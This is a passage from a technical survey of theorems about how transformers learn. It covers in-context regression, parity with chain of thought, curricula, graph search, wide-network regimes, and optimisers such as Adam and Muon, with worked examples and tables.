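When the step inside the layer starts from $W = 0$, the prediction is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\, m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$, which weights each label by the similarity between its transformed input and the transformed query. Training has to find features $m$ that suit all the functions in the training data, while the step inside the layer fits the particular function in the prompt.

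They tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. A transformer with all weights trained performed as well as one whose attention layer was fixed at the gradient-descent construction, and the two made similar predictions before and after the gradient step. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and these experiments are the evidence that training finds them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence proof covers nonlinear labels at test time, but their model has no feed-forward network, so it can do no better than the best linear fit.

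### Doubts about pretrained language models

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in language models arises from similar mechanisms. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) question this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, because a model pretrained on text is trained very differently from one trained on regression prompts. In all the results on linear regression, every training prompt is a regression problem, and the loss directly measures how well the model solves it from the examples. Text contains few such lists of examples, and the theorems don't imply that next-token prediction on text leads to the same weights.

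The architecture also differs. The one-step construction requires each input and its label to be in the same token, whereas in text they are separate. The construction adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order cannot matter. If shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer, the model is not taking a single gradient step on all of them together, though it could still be processing them one after another in some gradient-like way.

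Von Oswald and colleagues partly addressed the point about tokens by training a two-layer model on prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it was copying each label next to its input. The model then performed as well as one step of gradient descent, as expected if only the second layer was available to take a step. Training took about ten times as long and worked only with softmax in the first layer. Models with softmax and layer normalisation throughout also resembled the construction, but less closely than linear ones.

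The objection about training data still applies, because these models were also trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and named copying by induction heads as another mechanism.

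## Learning tasks that take several steps

Some tasks need a chain of intermediate results, each an input to the next. A transformer can compute these results inside its layers, or it can write them out as tokens before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Most training theorems for such tasks assume that the data contain more than questions and final answers.

### Why parity is hard to learn from answers alone

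The standard test case is parity. The input is $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The positions of these $k$ bits are the same for every input, but the learner isn't given them.

Take $k = 4$ and $y = x_1x_2x_3x_4$. If $x_1 = 1$, $y$ is still equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, because it depends on the other three bits. The same is true when two or three of the hidden bits are known. So $y$ is uncorrelated with each bit and with every product of two or three bits.

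A gradient measures how the model's error correlates with the effect of a small weight change. That effect has zero correlation with the answer unless it involves all $k$ hidden bits together. Suppose a model starts with uniform attention and applies a nonlinear function to the average of all $d$ input bits. The product of the hidden bits first appears in the $k$-th power of this average, with coefficient $k!/d^k$. For 64 input bits, the coefficient is about 0.0005 with two hidden bits and $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ with eight.

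Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a negative result for any differentiable model. It builds on a known lemma about the set $\mathcal H$ of possible parities, which are all uncorrelated with one another. If the target is a random member of $\mathcal H$ and $G$ bounds the size of the model's own gradients, then

$$\text{variance of the loss gradient across targets} \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

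With 32 hidden bits out of 64, $|\mathcal H|$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$, so the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are hidden, and a tiny error in the gradient can mask the difference. The theorem assumes that $k$ grows in proportion to $d$ and that an adversary chooses the gradient errors. With exponentially many examples, exponentially small errors are then enough to prevent any method from learning in polynomially many gradient steps. The trained model's squared error stays close to 1, the value for a model that always outputs 0.

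The result applies only to methods that use the gradient averaged over the examples. Gaussian elimination can find the hidden bits from a number of examples proportional to $d$, so the data contain enough information to determine them.

### Four bits as three pairs

Suppose we label the intermediate results $x_5 = x_1x_2$ and $x_6 = x_3x_4$ as well as the answer, $x_7 = x_5x_6$. For the input $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, these labels are $-1$, $1$ and $-1$. Each label is now a product of only two earlier tokens.

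Kim and Suzuki's model has one softmax head whose scores depend only on position, followed by a fixed function $\phi$ with $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(\pm1) = 1$. If the head divides its attention equally between two tokens, their average is 0 when they differ and $\pm1$ when they agree, so $\phi$ outputs their product. The model only has to learn which two tokens to attend to at each step.

To predict $x_5$ from zero weights, the model averages the four input bits to get $z$. Near zero, $\phi(z) \approx -1 + cz^2$ with $c > 0$, and

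$$z^2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac18\,(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_4 + x_2x_3 + x_2x_4 + x_3x_4).$$

One of these six products is $x_5$, and the other five are uncorrelated with it. A gradient step therefore raises attention to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lowers it to $x_3$ and $x_4$. If the target were $y$, all six products would be uncorrelated with it. For $d$ input bits, the signal for the correct pair is of order $1/d^2$, regardless of how many bits are hidden.

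The positive theorem uses teacher forcing, meaning the model receives the correct earlier results at every step of training. This makes each pair a separate problem, and the model learns them all in a single gradient step from slightly more than $d^2$ examples. At test time the model generates the intermediate results itself.

The proven gap between training with and without intermediate labels is smaller than this contrast suggests. With $d^{11+\varepsilon}$ examples, a method without intermediate labels needs more than about $d^{\varepsilon/4}$ gradient queries. For $d = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is only about three queries with $2^{72}$ examples, which is more than the $2^{64}$ possible inputs. The much larger gap requires exponentially many examples.

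### Training on the model's own steps

Without teacher forcing, the model computes $x_7$ from its own values of $x_5$ and $x_6$. Early in training, these values are close to $-1$ for every input, so they are useless to the later steps, and the gradients for those steps are misleading.

Kim and Suzuki add a self-check in which the model also processes random unlabeled strings. If any step outputs nearly $-1$ on every string, a filter sets the outputs of all later levels to zero. Each level can attend only to the levels below it, and the training procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers after every update. Under these conditions, the model learns one level per update, so it needs five updates for 32 hidden bits. Without teacher forcing, the model no longer receives the correct intermediate results as inputs, but the loss still compares every intermediate result with its correct value.

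The experiments compared four training methods on 64 bits, 32 of them hidden. Training on final answers alone got stuck almost immediately at the loss of a model that outputs zero. Training on intermediate labels without teacher forcing or self-checking improved some of the early steps, but never the final answer. The model solved the task with either teacher forcing or self-checking.

The labels provide most of the solution here because they divide the hidden bits into pairs, and the fixed function $\phi$ does the multiplication. For the first step on 64 bits, training has to choose one of 2,016 pairs. Checking which pair's product matches the label could also identify the right one.

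### Fewer examples and sparser attention

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, write the steps as a running parity of the hidden bits. If bits 1, 2 and 4 are hidden and the input is 0 1 0 1 0, the written steps are 0, 1 and 0. Each new bit equals the next hidden bit if the previous written bit is 0, and the opposite of that hidden bit if the previous written bit is 1. When the model treats these two cases separately, the new bit is perfectly correlated with that hidden bit and uncorrelated with every other input bit.

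The initial weights already separate the two cases. The embeddings are frozen and nearly orthogonal, and the feed-forward network starts with neurons that respond to particular positions and bit values. Training then follows the familiar order of output, attention, output. The feed-forward network first learns the correlation, the attention then moves to the hidden bit, and the feed-forward network finally learns the final rule. For an input of $n$ bits, about $n$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each final attention weight differs from 0 or 1 by less than $1/n^8$.

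A one-layer transformer of this kind can also represent parity without written steps, so the difficulty is in learning it. Wen and colleagues prove that if training makes only a constant number of passes over the data and has too little memory to retain what it needs from past examples, then training without the steps needs a number of examples exponential in $k$. The positive theorem and the construction cover $k$ roughly between $n/\log^5 n$ and $n/\log^4 n$. This range contains no whole number until the input has several thousand bits.

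The experiments used much shorter inputs and a GPT-2 architecture. With 100 bits, a one-layer model without written steps failed to learn within the limit of 10 million examples once four bits were hidden. With written steps, it learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$.

Repeated passes over the data make it easier to learn without written steps. For 6 hidden bits out of 20, most models without written steps learned from 10,000 examples within 1,000 passes, while a model with written steps took 5 passes. In one successful run without written steps, attention became sparse while the loss was still on its plateau. The same model failed with a million examples instead of 50,000.

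Wen and colleagues also found that attention in Alibaba's language model Qwen2-7B was sparser on school maths problems with worked solutions than on the same problems with only the final answer. But their measure uses only the token with the sparsest attention in each text, and worked solutions are longer, which could explain part of the difference.

### Why even pairs needs no written steps

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) compares two tasks on strings of $a$ and $b$. In even pairs, the task from Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments, the model must decide whether $ab$ and $ba$ together occur an even number of times. Each occurrence is a change of letter, so the number is even exactly when the first and last letters are the same. In parity check, the model must decide whether the number of $b$s is even, which depends on every letter.

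Their model has one softmax head and a linear output, with a separate one-hot vector for each letter at each position. The last letter supplies the query, so the model can compare it with the first. But the model cannot do parity check even on three letters. With the last letter fixed, the output has the same sign as a sum $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$, where $g_1$ depends only on the first letter, $g_2$ only on the second, and $g_3$ is constant. Adding the sums for the first two letters $aa$ and $bb$ therefore gives the same total as adding those for $ab$ and $ba$. Parity check requires the sums for $aa$ and $bb$ to have one sign and those for $ab$ and $ba$ the other, which would give the two totals opposite signs. The model of Wen and colleagues avoids this limit with its nonlinear feed-forward network.

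On even pairs, Huang, Liang and Yang train the attention and the output weights jointly from zero, in two phases:

1. Strings of one letter always have a positive label, which gives the first position a positive output weight. Attention then learns to favour the first letter if it matches the last and to avoid it otherwise. The output weights of the other positions become negative.
2. The attention barely changes. The output weights keep growing, but only logarithmically, and their direction comes close to the max-margin separator between the two classes.

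The step sizes help create these phases. In the first phase, the attention's step size is larger by a factor $\lambda$, which is at least of the order of the squared maximum length. The step size then drops. Huang, Liang and Yang argue that Adam has a similar effect. Their abstract gives a loss that falls as $1/t$, but the theorem's bound falls only as $1/\sqrt t$ and covers a limited number of steps.

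The trained model can do parity check without further training if a hand-written loop applies it repeatedly. At each step, the model compares the first and last letters, which is all it learned to do in training. The loop then appends $a$ if they match and $b$ if they don't, and deletes the first letter. For $abb$, the first step gives $bbb$ and the second appends a final $a$, which means the number of $b$s is even.

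In another version, the model learns to write the steps itself with teacher forcing. When the weights are zero, no single letter correlates with the targets, so the gradient is also zero. Huang, Liang and Yang solve this by adding the even-pairs loss on shorter strings. These include one-letter strings, which again give the output weights a nonzero gradient at the start of training.

### Easy examples instead of written steps

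In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) train a deep transformer to give the answer directly. One of their example prompts contains two facts, that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, followed by the question of what day John plays. To answer, the model must combine these facts with a third from its weights, that quarterbacks play football.

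In the formal task, $k$ permutations $\sigma_i$ of $N$ items appear in the prompt. They alternate with $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_i$ that are the same for every prompt:

$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can compute this. Its first layer applies one pair of permutations, and each later layer joins two chains of equal length, so five layers are enough for $k = 16$.

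About $kN \ln N$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. But a method that uses only approximate averages over examples of length $k$ needs either a number of queries or a precision that is exponential in $k$, because, as with parity, partial solutions are almost uncorrelated with the answer.

Adding shorter chains to the training data removes this barrier. The curriculum of Wang, Nichani and colleagues starts with chains of length 1 and doubles the length at each stage. Each stage takes one gradient step on the key-query matrices and one on the readout matrices. The theorem requires on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial in both $k$ and $N$.

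Training on a mixture of all these lengths also works, so the trainer doesn't need to order them. While a layer still attends uniformly, its output contains no information the next layer can use, so the next layer receives no gradient. The layers therefore learn one after another, even though all the data are available from the start.

The proofs fix every value matrix at its hand-built form and give each chain length its own readout, which assigns that length to one layer. Training must find the attention patterns, including the hidden permutations. In a less constrained test, a standard transformer with trained embeddings and feed-forward networks learned chains of length 4 from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but not from examples of length 4 alone.

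A curriculum can also start with written steps and gradually remove them. Ma and Sojoudi describe a 2026 theorem by Yixiao Huang and colleagues showing that a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns parity this way and ends up computing the steps internally.

### Chains longer than those in training

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies problems such as this one: $x_0$ is 3 o'clock, $x_1$ is $x_0$ plus two hours, and $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus five hours. The written steps are $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 10$. For each step, the model must find the clause that uses the latest variable and apply its action to that variable's value.

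The one-layer model learns these two abilities separately. First, the feed-forward network trains on one-step problems with uniform attention, which is enough because the prompt contains nothing irrelevant. Then the attention trains on two-step problems while the feed-forward network stays frozen. After training, the model can solve chains of length up to order $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $c$ is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.

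This is possible because training leaves only a share of order $d^{-c}$ of the attention on irrelevant clauses. A longer problem adds more irrelevant clauses, but the total attention on them stays negligible until their number approaches $d^c$. The theorem measures the accuracy of each step when the previous steps are correct.

The theorem also requires that exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with adding hours on a clock. Shuffling cups doesn't meet this requirement. If the state is the position of a ball under one of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move it from cup 1 to cup 2. A model that attends to the wrong clause may then still get the right answer, so the loss doesn't fully correct its attention. In this case, the trained model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. Self-training can extend that length. The model solves problems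 longer than those it has trained on, then trains on its own solutions, and each repetition doubles the length.

Written steps are probably also necessary for tracking shuffles of five or more objects. A transformer of fixed depth cannot track arbitrarily long sequences of these shuffles in a single pass, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal.

The architecture supplies part of the retrieval rule. Training updates only 2 of the 25 blocks of the key-query matrix, and these blocks compare the latest variable with the variable names in the other clauses. Within these blocks, the model has to learn that equal names should match.

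### Searching a graph

In all these tasks, each step has one correct continuation, but in graph search the model must choose between several possible continuations and go back if it reaches a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi study depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise goes back to the node it came from.

The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a target and a starting node, and the model writes the nodes it visits. For the edges $1 \to 2$, $1 \to 3$ and $3 \to 4$, a search from 1 to 4 might be 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. The first layer copies information from the preceding token, so that later tokens represent whole edges and moves. The second layer has two heads:

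- The forward head raises the score of every node that the current node has an edge to, and lowers the scores of visited nodes. After the return from 2 to 1, node 3 has a high score, while the contributions for node 2 cancel.
- The backtracking head adds up earlier moves into and out of the current node. Trips to a child and back cancel, which leaves the node's parent with a positive score. An unvisited child scores higher, so the parent wins only at a dead end.

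The first layer, the value and projection matrices, and the readout are fixed. Gradient flow trains four $N \times N$ blocks of the key-query matrices, where $N$ is the number of nodes. The training data use a single graph shape, a path to a hub with several dead ends. The loss averages over all ways to number the nodes.

This symmetry gives an invariant set in which each block has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. For 16 nodes, this reduces 1,024 numbers to 8. Training has to start in this set, with some diagonal values slightly larger than the off-diagonal ones. If all the values start out equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

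Ma and Sojoudi prove that the forward scores grow like $2\ln t$ and the backtracking scores like $\ln t$, so the preference for unvisited children gets stronger as training continues. The generalisation claim applies to all directed graphs with the same number of nodes and all valid partial searches. The worst-case loss, defined so that any correct move is acceptable, is at most of order $t^{-(N-1)/N}$. The exponent is slightly below 1 because the part of the search used for training never returns to the starting node.

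In experiments on 300 random graphs with 16 nodes, the model chose correctly in most situations from $t \approx 40$ on. The last errors, at nodes with an edge back to their parent, disappeared only at $t \approx 20{,}000$. Training on random batches of 128 numberings first pushed the weights well outside the invariant set, but they later returned to it almost exactly. The theorem does not guarantee this return.

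Generalising from one graph shape to all graphs is a strong result, but the fixed weights already contain most of the search algorithm. Training adjusts the heads to match equal nodes and sets the balance between going forward and going back.

The results on depth concern what a transformer can represent, and the training theorem covers only the two-layer model. On dense graphs, a one-layer model needs a size (heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision) of order $N^2$, whereas a two-layer model needs only about $N \ln N$. A hand-built transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can also check before each move whether the target is within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten, but this check does not guarantee a shorter search.

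## Wide networks, step sizes and other optimisers

A theorem about training depends on the model's width, the step size, and how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update. Theorists often choose these to make a proof possible rather than, as practitioners do, to train quickly.

### Wide models whose weights barely move

Suppose a layer has $H$ heads with random initial weights $\theta_h$, and the model adds up their outputs and divides by $\sqrt H$:

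$$f_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\sqrt H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} g(X; \theta_h).$$

The gradient for each head is then of order $1/\sqrt H$. If every head moves by about $1/\sqrt H$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $H \times \frac{1}{\sqrt H} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt H} = 1$. So the more heads there are, the less each has to move to fit the data. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

If the weights barely move, a linear approximation around their initial values $\theta_0$ stays accurate:

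$$f_\theta(X) \approx f_{\theta_0}(X) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(X)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

Training becomes linear regression on fixed features, which are the gradients at initialisation. It depends on the inputs only through the inner products $K(X,X') = \nabla f_{\theta_0}(X)^\top \nabla f_{\theta_0}(X')$, called the neural tangent kernel. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the vector $r$ of training errors satisfies $dr/dt = -Kr$ in suitable units, so every error shrinks exponentially if the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is positive.

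The argument hardly depends on the architecture. Hron and colleagues (2020) extended it to attention with infinitely many heads, and Arda and colleagues use the same kind of argument in their convergence analysis, which keeps the softmax. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) treats each token vector as a separate training sample, so existing tools for two-layer networks apply.

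The lazy regime can explain a low training loss, but not a learned attention pattern. Suppose 10,000 heads each spread their attention evenly over ten tokens. If each head's scores move by about 0.01, its attention to the relevant token rises from 10 per cent to about 10.1 per cent. These small changes may add up to a correct prediction, but no head has learned to attend to the relevant token. An induction head, by contrast, puts nearly all its attention on one position.

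Real attention may not approach this limit. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that the distance between attention and its tangent kernel grows with width instead of shrinking. The paper also proves that linearised attention cubes the condition number of the data's matrix of inner products, so a ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest eigenvalues becomes a million.

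### Wide models whose weights do move

With a factor of $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt H$, each head has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by an amount of order 1, so attention patterns can change however many heads there are. The limit as $H$ tends to infinity is then the mean-field limit, in which a probability distribution over head weights replaces the list of heads and training gradually moves this distribution.

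The loss can be convex in the distribution of weights across heads even if it is not convex in the weights themselves. Suppose a head with weights $a$ and $b$ multiplies its input by $ab$, and the correct factor is 1. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are both correct, but a head with their average, $(0,0)$, multiplies its input by 0. If half of the heads have the first pair and half the second, the average output is still correct.

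Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, use this convexity to prove global convergence for a single attention layer. The layer reads a fixed context, its prediction is an average over tokens, and the loss is convex in that prediction. Training follows gradient flow with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and with random noise of strength $\beta$. It therefore minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights, minus $\beta$ times the entropy of the distribution. The gap between this objective and its minimum shrinks exponentially.

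The proof needs a log-Sobolev inequality, a technical condition which ensures that the noise spreads the heads towards their equilibrium at a guaranteed rate. The easiest way to satisfy this condition is to use strong enough weight decay, which leaves each head with a single best setting of its weights. But then all the heads approach the same setting as the noise goes to zero, so they can't specialise.

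Liu and Herty also assume that a head's gradient grows at most linearly with its weights, and give softmax attention as an example. Softmax attention meets this assumption only while its weights stay bounded. For example, when the query weights are zero, multiplying the key and value weights by 10 makes the gradient for the query weights 100 times as large.

With several layers, the prediction is no longer an average over heads, since later heads act on what earlier heads have produced. The convexity is lost, and Liu and Herty prove only local convergence for deep models. They use a squared loss and require the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel to lie between $\lambda_0 > 0$ and $\Lambda$ at the start. If $L_K$ measures how fast the kernel can change, the initial excess loss must be at most

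$$\frac{\lambda_0^4}{16\, L_K\, (\lambda_0 + 2\Lambda L_K)} .$$

For $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\Lambda = L_K = 1$, that is 0.000003, so the model must almost have solved the task before training begins. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) gives a similar guarantee as long as the tangent kernels of the attention layers stay well conditioned. This conditioning is hard to ensure in advance, although one could check it numerically during training.

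### Why proofs use tiny steps or huge ones

If the gradient of the loss $L(\theta)$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, a gradient step of size $\eta \le 1/\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$. Proofs of joint training usually rely on a bound of this kind, because they have to control every step. The step sizes they allow can be very small, such as at most order $T^{-5/2}$ for learning fixed positions in sequences of length $T$.

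Other proofs, such as those by Han and Ghoshdastidar and by Vural and colleagues, take one huge step on the attention weights. If the weights start at zero, a step of size $\eta$ sets each token's score to $\eta$ times its negative gradient. If the negative gradient is 0.001 higher for the relevant token than for 99 others, a step of size 10 produces a lead of 0.01, which barely changes the attention. A step of size 10,000 produces a lead of 10 and gives the relevant token 99.6 per cent of the attention.

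The proof then only needs to show that the first gradient ranks the tokens correctly. If the ranking is wrong, a huge step puts nearly all the attention on the wrong token. The softmax gradient for the relevant token is then close to zero, so later steps can hardly correct the mistake.

### Two facts in one memory

Large steps have a different effect in an associative memory without attention. Cabannes, Simsek and Bietti (2024) analysed how gradient descent trains a single such memory. Li, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon Learns Facts Better* that this analysis showed how token frequencies and correlated embeddings affect the learning of facts and the interference between them. Both effects appear with as few as two facts.

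Let the first fact make up 90 per cent of the examples and the second 10 per cent. The two input embeddings have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6. The two possible answers have orthogonal embeddings of length 1. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the lead of the correct logit over the wrong one, and $q_i = 1/(1+e^{m_i})$ for the probability of the wrong answer. A step of size $\eta$ on the cross-entropy loss changes the leads by

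$$\Delta m_1 = 2\eta\,(0.9\,q_1 - 0.06\,q_2), \qquad \Delta m_2 = 2\eta\,(0.1\,q_2 - 0.54\,q_1).$$

Training on either fact raises that fact's lead and, because the inputs are similar, lowers the other's lead by 0.6 times as much. At the start, $q_1 = q_2 = \tfrac12$, so the frequent fact's examples lower the rare fact's lead by more than the rare fact's own examples raise it. With $\eta = 20$, training proceeds as follows.

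| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for the frequent fact | 0 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Lead for the rare fact | 0 | −8.8 | −4.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

With the large step size, the first step raises the loss above its starting value. The frequent fact is then so well learned that it has almost no gradient, and the rare fact recovers while the frequent fact loses some of its lead. With $\eta = 1$ the loss falls at every step, but the rare fact's lead first drops to −0.8 and becomes positive only at step 23, when the loss is still 0.11. The model learns both facts sooner with the large step size, despite the initial spike in loss.

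The spike occurs only when the step is large, the two facts have unequal frequencies and their inputs are correlated. If the facts were equally common, or their inputs were orthogonal, the first step would raise both leads. A proof that assumes orthogonal embeddings therefore excludes this source of instability as well as interference in the memory.

### Adam and Muon

Practitioners rarely train language models with plain gradient descent, and usually use Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If the gradient changes slowly and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the result is close to $+1$ or $-1$. Theorists therefore study sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

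The newer optimiser Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient, $U \Sigma V^\top$, and updates the weights with $UV^\top$, which replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications.

The two facts show why this could help. If they belong to a large vocabulary instead of having just two possible answers, the first gradient step adds approximately

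$$0.9\, u_1 v_1^\top + 0.1\, u_2 v_2^\top$$

to the memory, up to the step size, where $v_i$ are the inputs and $u_i$ the answers. For the rare input, the correct answer scores 0.10 and the frequent fact's answer scores 0.54. The singular values of this matrix are 0.90 and 0.08. After Muon sets both to 1, the correct answer scores 0.84 and the wrong one 0.55. With only two answers there would be no such benefit. The gradient would then have a single nonzero singular value, and Muon would merely rescale it.

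### How many facts one step can store

Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, prove how this advantage grows with the size of the memory. The input and answer embeddings are random vectors of dimension $d$, each fact has its own answer, and the $i$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$. Leaving out logarithms, one step on the population loss stores

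$$d^{\,1/(2\alpha)} \;\text{ facts with gradient descent, and }\; d^{\,1 + 1/(2\alpha)} \;\text{ with Muon.}$$

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, that is 10 facts compared with 100,000. The first figure agrees with the estimate by Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, in which interference of about $1/\sqrt d$ exceeds the signal from rarer facts. Many of the gradient's singular values are around $d^{-\alpha}$ or below. Muon raises these to order 1, which multiplies the strength of rare facts by about $d^\alpha$ while interference stays near $1/\sqrt d$.

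A batch of $B$ examples limits both methods to about $B^{1/\alpha}$ facts, because rarer facts seldom appear in the batch. In the same example, larger batches stop helping gradient descent at about 100 examples but keep helping Muon up to about $10^{10}$.

The theorem covers a smoothed version of Muon, in which a singular value $z$ becomes $z/\sqrt{z^2 + \lambda^2}$. For the cross-entropy loss, it also requires a vocabulary of order $d^{2\alpha+2}$, which would be $10^{24}$ tokens here. This requirement does not apply to a simpler loss that only rewards the correct score. In experiments with exact Muon, the cross-entropy loss and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the measured exponents agreed with the predictions for both optimisers.

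One step of Muon also matches one step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss and needs much more computation. The match depends on random embeddings with the same variance in every direction. When Kim and colleagues made the variances unequal, Muon lost some of its capacity but Newton's method did not.

### Where gradient descent catches up

Over several steps, the advantage comes at the start. Kim and colleagues calculate the number of stored facts by assuming, for simplicity, that each learned fact drops out of the gradient completely. The table shows this number as a power of $d$ for $\alpha = 2$, with unlimited data and the best step sizes.

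| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Muon | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 1.82 |

Gradient descent stays exactly four steps behind, and both exponents approach 2. Both optimisers can therefore approach the capacity of about $d^2$ facts, which does not depend on the optimiser. But gradient descent needs larger and larger steps to keep this pace, and Kim and colleagues found such a schedule numerically unstable. They only conjecture the multi-step result for actual Muon. In their simulations, Muon's exponents mostly matched the conjecture, but less well for small $\alpha$ and many steps. Gradient descent with increasing step sizes caught up with Muon later in training.

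They also trained two-layer transformers to recall pairs of tokens from a context of 24. Muon was more accurate than AdamW and stochastic gradient descent at all model sizes, with the best learning rate for each. Muon and AdamW performed about the same when all tokens were equally common, but as frequencies became more unequal, AdamW became much less accurate while Muon's accuracy hardly changed. Contrary to the theory of a single memory, Muon stopped benefiting from larger batches sooner than the other two, because it approached perfect accuracy at smaller batch sizes.

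### Subjects catch up with relations

In the factual-recall task of Nichani and colleagues, gradient flow learns relations before subjects if subjects far outnumber relations. Li, Di and colleagues calculate the length of this delay for different optimisers. They use the same linear attention model with orthogonal embeddings of length 1, but give each of the $SR$ facts its own answer. The initial weights are small, positive and equal for subjects and relations.

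By symmetry, a few numbers describe training, and the probability of the correct answer is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (S-1)\,e^{-a_S}} \times \frac{1}{1 + (R-1)\,e^{-a_R}} .$$

The numbers $a_S$ and $a_R$ measure how well the model has learned the subjects and the relations, respectively. Under gradient flow, the subject part takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long as the relation part to reach a given accuracy. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, it takes twice as long. Under the continuous-time version of Muon, the two parts take nearly the same time for any $S$ and $R$. Each subject occurs less often than each relation, so it contributes a smaller singular value to the gradient of the output weights, but Muon removes this difference.

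Muon also speeds up the end of training. Under gradient flow, once the error is small, halving the target error nearly doubles the total training time, because the gradient shrinks along with the error. Muon rescales the gradient, so the time grows only with the logarithm of the inverse target error. Normalised gradient descent had a similar advantage for Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's attention layer.

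To test the prediction, Li, Di and colleagues trained a 35-million-weight version of Pythia on six facts about each of 8,192 fictional people, using stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Muon in separate runs. With all three optimisers, the model at first learned the relations much better than the subjects. The subject error barely fell before step 10,000 with stochastic gradient descent. It fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, accuracy was similar with all three.

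Learning the harder part faster is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues (2026), cited by Li, Di and colleagues, show that a simplified Muon can remove linear attention's tendency to learn simple solutions first. The separate drops in the loss that Zhang, Singh and colleagues derived for in-context regression may therefore be specific to gradient descent. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, losing this tendency sometimes made models worse at finding structure shared between tasks, or more reliant on misleading features.

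### Adam depends on the choice of embeddings

A proof for one-hot embeddings normally covers every other set of orthogonal embeddings of length 1. Rotating the embeddings rotates the gradients in the same way, and gradient flow and Muon then rotate the weights to match. This argument does not hold for sign descent, which acts on each entry of a matrix separately.

Li, Di and colleagues compare one-hot embeddings with Hadamard embeddings, which are also orthogonal but have entries of equal size, some positive and some negative. Under sign flow, the time to learn the subjects divided by the time to learn the relations depends strongly on which embedding is used. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

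| Subjects | Relations | Answers | Ratio | For $S = 64$, $R = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | One-hot | One-hot | 1 | 1 |
| Hadamard | One-hot | Hadamard | $\sqrt R$ | 4 |
| One-hot | Hadamard | Hadamard | $1/\sqrt S$ | 1/8 |

In the last row, the model learns the subjects first. So under sign descent, and presumably under Adam, whether a model learns relations before subjects depends on more than the task. A trained model's embeddings are neither one-hot nor Hadamard, so we can't predict from the table which order Adam will produce in practice.

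### Which margin the attention maximises

Under gradient descent, attention weights can keep growing while their direction approaches a maximum-margin solution. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for Muon with softmax attention. The proof assumes orthogonal token embeddings and two-stage training. Muon first trains the output matrix on single-token contexts. That matrix is then frozen, and Muon trains the merged key-query matrix $W$ on the full dataset.

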